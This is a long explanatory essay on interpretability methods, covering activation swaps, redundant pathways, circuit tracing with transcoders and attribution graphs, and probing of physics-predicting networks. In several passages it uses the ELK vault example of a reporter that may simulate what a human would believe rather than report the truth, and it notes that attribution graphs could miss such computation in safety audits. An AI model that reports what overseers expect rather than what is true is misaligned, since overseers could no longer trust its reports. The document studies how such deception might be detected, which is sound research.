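Liao and Cao write that the energy direction begins to matter once the training objective rewards energy. But according to their appendix, the second readout is a small additional network, or head, trained on the frozen activations of the first, so the pendulum model's weights and computation did not change. The +0.97 therefore shows that the new head uses the energy direction, as expected of a head trained to output something that depends on energy. This result is a useful check that the swap can detect dependence, but it is not evidence that the pendulum model uses energy under any objective.

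In ELK's terms, the head is a reporter and the pendulum model is the predictor. A reporter could answer questions about energy correctly even if the predictor did not use energy to make its prediction. According to Christiano and colleagues, one sign that a predictor knows a fact is that tracking the fact helps explain why it forecasts well. If Liao and Cao are right about the pendulum, tracking energy does not help explain why the model forecasts well.

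Their simulated wave, for which they trained separate networks, gives better evidence about objectives. A network trained on an energy-dependent target represented energy with an *R*² of 0.99, compared with 0.13 for one trained to predict the next state. These results also mean that the wave isn't a case of decodable energy going unused, although their main table lists it as one.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. At a given angle, more energy means a faster swing, so extra energy should make the velocity more positive if the pendulum is moving right and more negative if it is moving left. Suppose a network did use energy, and a swap that added one unit shifted the predicted velocity by +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. With equal numbers of both, the transfer correlation would be about zero even though every prediction had depended on energy. The slope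 that Liao and Cao report alongside the correlation has the same problem, since it also keeps the sign of the change. A more convincing test would measure the size of the change in each episode, ignoring its sign, and compare it with the effect of a random swap.

A high correlation doesn't show whether the prediction in a particular episode depended on energy either. The swap could still have no effect in some episodes, perhaps because the network handles them differently. To find out whether one prediction depended on energy, a researcher would have to swap donor values into that episode and see what happens to that prediction.

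Another difficulty is that the network may store energy along several directions. Overwriting one of them then leaves the others intact, and later layers can still read the original value. Liao and Cao therefore call their positive results lower bounds. In pendulum networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units, the transfer correlation for the energy readout was 0.70, 0.37 and 0.19, while the probe's *R*² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the drop to additional copies in the larger networks. Copies could also explain their negative results, by hiding real use of energy in predicting the next state. They partly address this by swapping up to 16 dimensions at once in the pendulum model, but these swaps still had no more effect than random ones.

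Some of Liao and Cao's numbers need caution. They list a correlation of −1.02 for the momentum of two bodies joined by a spring, which is impossible because correlations lie between −1 and 1. A more conservative analysis of the pendulum gives +0.17 for the second readout instead of +0.97. The *r* of +0.97 across twelve models reflects two clusters, one that fails and one that succeeds, so it doesn't show much about whether the gap could rank models in between. They advise treating a large gap as a sign that a model represents a quantity without using it, as in the pendulum, but in the twelve-model experiment a large gap is supposed to mark the models that do use it. The results still support the narrower conclusion that high decodability doesn't establish use, since all twelve models had the same *R*² and half of them failed.

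### When a swap overstates use

A swap can also create a dependence that the model doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens. In an example with invented numbers, one unit holds the energy, but no later layer uses that unit. A second unit is always 0, and later layers add twice its value to the output. The researcher swaps along a direction that gives both units equal weight. If the original energy is 1 and the donor's is 3, the swap adds 1 to each unit, and the output rises by 2, which equals the difference in energy. The output appears to depend on energy only because the swap activated a dormant pathway through the second unit.

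How often this happens in practice is disputed, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The more general problem is that interventions put a network into states it would not reach by itself, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found to be common across many methods.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the entire state at the same place, which requires no training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they trained a direction to make the model respond to one film review as if it had read another. Swapping along this direction just before the output had three times the effect of swapping the entire state. This can happen only if the rest of the state shifts the output the opposite way, and training that rewards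 ever larger effects finds such directions. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Liao and Cao fitted their direction to energy, not to the output, so their training did not reward larger effects on the output.

### Two pathways to the same answer

Mueller illustrates redundancy with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so if we test for causes by removing one rock at a time, we find none.

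The same can happen in the vault. Suppose a reporter has one pathway that reads the world variable (whether the diamond is there) and another that reads the evidence variable (whether a human would think so). It answers "yes" if either pathway is on. In the episode under study, the diamond is on its pedestal in full view of the camera, so the answer is "yes". The donor is an episode in which the pedestal is visibly empty, so both pathways are off. The table gives the reporter's answer after different swaps, first if both pathways always operate, and then if the evidence pathway is a backup that operates only when the world pathway is off.

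| Replaced with the donor's value | Both always active | Evidence pathway is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes |
| World pathway | yes | yes |
| Evidence pathway | yes | yes |
| Both pathways | no | no |
| World pathway, with the evidence pathway frozen at its original output | yes | no |

Replacing either pathway changes nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the answer depended on neither. The combined swap shows that it depended on the pair. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for this, which for two components is

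effect of replacing both = effect of replacing A + effect of replacing B + interaction.

If a change from "yes" to "no" counts as 1, the example gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. The entire effect comes from the interaction, which no test of a single component can measure.

We can also swap in the other direction, starting from the empty vault, where the answer is "no", and inserting the world pathway's value from the original episode. The answer becomes "yes", so this pathway is sufficient for a "yes". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about an OR gate, where removing one input has no effect but restoring one does. The reverse is true of an AND gate.

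The combined swap gives the same result in both columns, although they describe different episodes. If both pathways are always active, each was enough for the answer, and it is arbitrary to credit only one. If the evidence pathway is a backup, it was off in the original episode, and the world pathway produced the answer alone. The test in the last row distinguishes these cases by keeping the backup off. It follows a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies to individual predictions. Under this definition, a cause must be a minimal set of variables that could have been changed to prevent the outcome, possibly while other variables were held at their actual values. The cause is therefore the pair of pathways in the first column and the world pathway alone in the second.

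Backups exist in real language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers remove an attention layer, later parts of the network can compensate, and asked whether responsibility for the output lies with the original layer or with the parts that step in. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this compensation in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete by choosing the right name from two. One backup component contributed 0.05 to the model's preference for the right name in the intact network, but 0.31 after they removed the components that normally supply the name. It is less clear whether real models contain cases like the first column, where several pathways are active at once and each is enough by itself. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated such cases in large language models, where components with similar effects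 usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect.

Compensation can occur without a second pathway. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 other directions that these neurons could influence, 52 acted as counterweights, pushing against the verdict in proportion to the main neurons' signal. When a researcher removes that signal, the counterweights stop pushing, which looks like a backup switching on. Weakening the signal gradually helps to separate the two explanations, because a backup that switches on at some threshold should produce a jump. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response changed almost linearly instead.

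For all these tests, the researcher must already have candidate pathways. Twenty candidates give more than a million combinations to swap, so testing every one is impractical. An attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to one answer, can narrow the search.

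## How is a single answer traced back to the concepts that produced it?

Researchers build an attribution graph by circuit tracing, which works backwards from the answer and doesn't require them to start with candidate pathways. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe it in detail in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024.

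### Replacing neurons with features

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which use neurons to process the information at each position. Every layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers train a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of an MLP layer from its input using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x*(*ℓ*) is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, the activations of the features at that layer are

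*a*(*ℓ*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*ℓ*) *x*(*ℓ*)).

*E*(*ℓ*) is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = *D*(1, *ℓ*) *a*(1) + *D*(2, *ℓ*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*ℓ*, *ℓ*) *a*(*ℓ*),

where *D*(*k*, *ℓ*) contains what each feature of layer *k* writes to layer *ℓ*. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it mainly limits how many features are active rather than how strongly. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

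The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer, so the graph shows several nodes for one signal. When Ameisen and colleagues asked their research model to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

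### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

Explaining a single answer requires a closer match to the original model, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws from the others) and the normalisation factors (which rescale the network's activations) at the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. Every step except the features'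 thresholds is linear, so the contributions to a feature add up.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*).

Here *a*(*s*) is the source's activation and *w*(*s* → *t*) is its effective weight. The algorithm computes the weight by tracing the source's output along every path through the frozen attention and the residual stream, and adding up how much arrives in the direction the target reads.

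Suppose, with invented numbers, that three nodes feed a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so its edge is 2. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so its edge is 1.2. An error node contributes −0.2. The total is 3, which is above the "Austin" feature's threshold of 1.5, so that feature has an activation of 3. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1, which is below the threshold, and the activation would be zero. Removing the "Texas" feature therefore removes all 3 units of activation, although its edge accounts for only 2. Edges measure how much each node contributed to the activation that occurred, but finding out what would have happened otherwise requires an intervention.

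Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2/3.4, or 59%, of the input to the "Austin" feature. If that feature supplies half of the input to the final answer and "Texas" supplies another 20% directly, the total influence of "Texas" on the answer is 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.2, or about 0.49. With all the rescaled edges in a matrix *A*, the same calculation for every pair of nodes and paths of every length is

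*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the calculation takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Most of the work comes afterwards. A researcher labels the features by looking at the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote, and groups features with similar roles into *supernodes*.

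### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence or a direct association between the two cities.

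In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which promotes the answer. The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that exists alongside this two-step route. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a "capital" supernode that includes four features that respond most strongly to the English word, one that also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and another that responds to words for "capital" in several languages.

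Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by suppressing one supernode at a time in the original model, setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

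They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with "California" features leading to "Sacramento". In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, much as in an interchange intervention, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why "California" features produce the capital of California.

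The swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through that step. Setting the "Texas" features to a negative value removes their support for "Austin" and also pushes against it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they often need negative values to change an answer, and that they often activate new features well above their typical strength. They suspect that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that the two-step route can determine the answer when amplified, but the shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin". A researcher could test this by setting the "Texas" features to zero and leaving the direct edges from "Dallas" in place, though any copies of "Texas" among the error nodes would remain.

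Some of the agreement between the graph and these interventions is also automatic. The intervention holds the MLP outputs at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Only indirect effects and effects on later features or the output can differ from it. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the output the most important evidence, and they chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. But Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look somewhat more accurate than they are.

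### Parts of the computation missing from the graph

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model refusing a request for malware in which scrambled spelling disguises the harmful words. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show what set off the refusal. The transcoder reconstructs unusual text poorly, and its dictionary of features is too small to cover every concept the model may have, which makes graphs less useful for investigating strange behaviour.

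Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that responds to whatever text follows "(B)". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that knowledge acted through attention. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to find three other features that seem to respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. Graphs for a reporter in the vault could have the same gap. If the reporter's attention selects between a position that holds the diamond's location and one that holds the predicted video, the graph could show which position supplied the answer but not why the attention selected it.

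The graph also leaves out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but familiar names suppress them, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan will not show them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

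Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, including one where the model worked backwards from a user's hint. The prompts were not a random sample, and "satisfying" was their own judgement, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Still, with a success rate this low, not finding a suspicious pathway in a graph is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety audits, where they think the method would very likely miss the important computation.

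### Whether the graph describes the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the Dallas graph explains the substitute model, and explains Claude only if the substitute is faithful. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test without having corresponding parts. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this can happen even with a transcoder that perfectly reconstructs every activation in its training data, and they give a likely example from the Copenhagen prompt. With single-layer transcoders, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph can't show this reinforcement, so if it happens in the original model, the graph is wrong about how the model works.

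The added errors guarantee that the local replacement model gives the right answer, so getting it right is no evidence either way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that this guarantee covers only the given input. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. In another test, they removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. An influential node in a graph is therefore likely to matter in the original model, but a long chain of edges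 should be checked separately.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for judging the replacement model as a whole, without error terms to correct it, because it should be able to explain behaviour by itself. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model, and ran this kind of test. With transcoders replacing 32 of its MLP layers and no error terms, the model still produced images with the right composition, objects in the right places and roughly the right shapes. Textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. A graph from these transcoders is presumably more reliable for explaining a dog's position in the image than the texture of its fur.

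The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". If that is right, training transcoders may often be unnecessary. Some researchers already trace circuits through the model's own neurons.

### Automating the labels and groups

Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, so labelling by hand is impractical. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

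In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to describe and group the features in a graph. They traced answers by Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with an open-source library from Anthropic. GPT-5 mini then described each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Next, it grouped the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged or dropped supernodes. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about five cents.

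Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The annotator found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the annotator missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph didn't contain any. Setting the features in these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Setting features to zero is a cleaner intervention than using negative values, as in the Dallas experiment, because it removes a signal without adding the opposite one.

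The 97 cases don't measure how often the annotator, GPT-5 mini, would find an intermediate step that the model had not used. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's top three predictions, and it can supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it can guess what a sensible graph should contain. However, the interventions make it unlikely that many of the groups were spurious. A stronger test would include questions that the model answers from memory, where the correct annotation has no intermediate step.

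Another approach is to group features by what they do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses a language model to write prompts related to the original one, then groups the features by how they respond. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, without transcoders. It computes which input tokens contributed to each neuron's activation and which candidate next tokens the neuron promoted or suppressed. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both. A neuron that responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" therefore isn't grouped with one that responds to "Dallas" and suppresses "Austin", although descriptions of the texts that activate them might be identical.

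On questions about state capitals, ADAG recovered groups of neurons for the city, the state and the capital without anyone reading the graph, although Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand. It also found groups responsible for one case of harmful medical advice from the model, and changing their activations changed the model's behaviour.

### What a label is evidence for

A label such as "Texas" is a hypothesis based on a sample of texts. Ameisen and colleagues saw how unreliable such labels are when they studied addition, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature detects that the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, but they had first labelled it as a feature for sums that end in 5, because a 5 came next in the sample texts. They made many such mistakes, and expect the problem to be worse for concepts such as refusal, where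 nobody can list every case.

One way to test a label is to have a language model predict the activations from it without seeing them. Arora and colleagues have one model propose labels and another predict, from each label, how much every input token contributes to the group and how much the group promotes each possible next token. A label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For the groups in the capitals task, human labels averaged 0.78 on inputs and 0.65 on outputs, while the model's labels averaged 0.77 and 0.81. A good average can still hide a poor label for an important group. The model's label for "say Austin" scored only 0.44 on inputs, compared with 0.67 for the human label.

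Patel and colleagues use an easier test. A language model reads the description of a supernode and picks which of ten feature descriptions belongs to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups of the top 50 features, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. The test doesn't require fine distinctions, because the nine wrong options are features that the annotator left ungrouped, many because they were irrelevant to the prompt. The same pipeline produced labels for arithmetic that were too coarse to show how the model adds, a problem the score might not reflect.

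Interventions test whether a label describes a feature's effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had kept the approximate size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The labels were precise enough to predict that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but not what the new digit would be.

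Even a label that passes these tests may be right only for one prompt. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with its role in the Dallas question. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a general "say 'during'" feature using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, but no single feature was active on all twelve. The general concept in a diagram may therefore be a group of more specific features that the researcher assembled, and a different question about Texas could activate different ones.

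In the vault example, labels have the same weakness as probes. If a transcoder had one feature for "the diamond is there" and another for "the camera shows a diamond", an annotator who saw only ordinary text could give both the same label, and that label would score highly for both in a prediction test on similar text. Grouping adds to the risk. Patel and colleagues tell their annotator to merge features that are equivalent in the context of the prompt, and these two look equivalent when the diamond is in plain view. If the annotator merged them, the graph would have a single "diamond" supernode whether the reporter was a direct translator or a human simulator.

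## Does a model that predicts motion use physics?

Motion is a good subject for these methods because researchers know which abstractions are correct and can calculate their values exactly. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be without an underlying law of force. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither.

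### Testing a network on new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the planets' coordinates at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. For the next step, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet had not moved.

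To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers studied how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. They preferred this to probing its activations because probing can't show which of the decodable quantities the network uses. Someone who knows Newton's laws and sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity would guess that it depends on masses, distances and velocities. A network that has learned these laws should have a similar inductive bias.

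Their *inductive bias probe* measures this bias (despite the name, it doesn't read activations). The researcher specifies the states that a good model of the world would distinguish, and invents many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. Next, the researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new examples, and compares the copies' outputs on other inputs. If the outputs are all 0 or 1, there are two scores:

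respecting state = *P*(same output | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − *P*(same output | different states)

Vafa and colleagues score how well a model respects states and how well it distinguishes them, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the state is the board. A transformer that almost always produced legal moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same architecture untrained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not produced a bias towards the board. The trained network was worse at distinguishing two boards if they allowed the same moves (0.46) than if they allowed different ones (0.63). It seems to have learned a coarser abstraction that was enough to choose legal moves.

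For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity of the planet and the sun. The outputs in the fine-tuning datasets were weighted sums of these quantities. The network often gave similar outputs for planets in very different states, and different outputs for planets in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force itself, which has the size

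*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

The researchers summarised the model's outputs using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of data, the search returned five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance *r*. When the researchers replaced the model with a simple method that had access to the true states, the search recovered the correct law from all five samples.

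The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. According to the appendix, the five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the fine-tuned network is the same each time. The samples do not differ systematically, so there is no reason to expect the network to use a different law for each. More likely, no simple formula describes its outputs, and the search returns a different poor fit each time.

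The data also make the force task harder. Under Newton's law, a planet's acceleration depends on the sun's mass but not on its own, and the simulation leaves out the planets' pull on each other. A planet's mass therefore has almost no effect on its orbit, and nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. The simple method had an advantage because it received the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test system in the training data. They also ran two other tests, one on our solar system with the forces rescaled so that the masses did not matter, and one on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their motion. The results were still poor. For the pairs, the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

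In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining positions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

These results describe the orbit network's average behaviour after further training. They are strong evidence that the network had not learned force as a general concept it could apply to new tasks. They are much weaker evidence about how it calculated any particular orbit, because it could have computed something like a force in a form that fine-tuning did not reveal.

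### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the same network and found a possible cause of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. Each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings with an *R*² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

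Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. However, the 0.86 only measures what a linear probe can read from the embeddings. Every bin has its own token, so later layers have access to the exact bin, and the network must have used fairly precise positions to predict orbits so well. The poor map may make forces harder to learn, but not impossible to compute.

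They studied how such maps form in a simpler case, a point moving back and forth along a line. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. The reason seems to be that small errors accumulate when a network continues from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the positions during training, and their network then outperformed those with bins.

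Better coordinates were still not enough to give a precise representation of force. That required a short context, meaning that the network receives only a few past positions. Newton's law makes two positions sufficient. If **r** is the planet's current position relative to the sun, *M* is the sun's mass and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r** − **r**(previous) − *GM* **r** Δ*t*² / |**r**|³.

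The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the sun's pull. Suppose a planet is moving in a circle of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves this point by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that receives 100 past positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

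Liu and colleagues trained linear probes throughout each network to tell these computations apart, and recorded the best result from any layer. For the Newtonian computation, they looked for the size of the force and its two components. For the Keplerian computation, they looked for the ellipse's two half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

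| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

For context lengths in between, longer contexts made the ellipse easier to decode and the force harder. Longer contexts also gave more accurate forecasts, so the network that predicted best was not the one that best represented the force. Liu and colleagues think the forecasts improved because a fitted curve is more robust to noise.

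The probes show only that these quantities are present, as energy was in the pendulum network. Liu and colleagues did no swaps to test whether the networks use them. Both sets of quantities are also fairly easy to decode from both networks, as we would expect. By the formula above, the force is roughly a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions, so a linear probe could find an approximate force in any network that represents all three, however it arrived at its prediction. Two positions a known time apart also determine the whole ellipse, because *GM* is the same for every orbit in the data. The evidence for two different computations is therefore the gap between 0.9 and nearly 1 in the probe results.

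The restricted context is better evidence, and it applies to every prediction. A network that receives only two positions cannot fit a curve to a long history. It might still interpolate between memorised orbits instead of computing a force. An interchange intervention could help rule this out. If the network uses the force as Newton's law requires, swapping in a force one unit larger should move the predicted position by Δ*t*², or 0.04, in the direction of the force. In the network with 100 positions, swapping the ellipse's parameters should move the prediction onto the donor's ellipse.

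### Energy, direction and vortices in larger models

Researchers built these orbit networks to study physics, but language models can also forecast simple motion from numbers in a prompt, without being trained to do so. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses connected by springs over 32 to 512 time steps. The model then predicted the third mass's position for the next 32 steps, and its predictions were more accurate when it had a longer history. Just before each prediction, some units in its residual stream correlated with the system's energy. The correlations with kinetic and potential energy were strongest in the middle layers and grew with the length of the history.

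The evidence is weakest for total energy, which stays constant throughout a trajectory. Song and colleagues analysed 20 successful forecasts and 20 failed ones, so each group contained only 20 different values of total energy. A unit that tracked another property of the trajectory, such as how far the masses swing, could easily correlate with total energy. Song and colleagues compared energy with random numbers of a similar size, but this doesn't rule out such a unit. The evidence for kinetic and potential energy is more convincing because they change from one time step to the next.

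Song and colleagues also estimated how much a small change in each unit would affect the probability of the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, the units that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have more influence, particularly in the middle layers. This was not true of units that correlated with the third mass's position, a number the model could have copied from the prompt. The result is only tentative evidence that the model uses energy on average, because they did not change the energy represented inside the model and check whether the forecast changed to match. The contrast with failed forecasts is not very informative either, because most of those had collapsed into a nearly constant line.

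Video models have to work out motion from pixels. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. They trained probes at every layer to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from near chance to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump. In simulated videos of a moving ball, probes could read its speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through.

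The order in which quantities become decodable says little about whether a computation is physical. Acceleration was decodable no later than velocity, and Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against something like a physics engine, a program that tracks an object's state and derives each quantity from the previous one. But physics doesn't require a separate velocity step. If a ball is at positions 0, 1 and 3 in successive frames, its velocities are 1 and 2, and its acceleration is 1. The acceleration can also be computed directly from the positions, as 3 − 2 × 1 + 0 = 1, and the orbit formula contains this same combination of positions.

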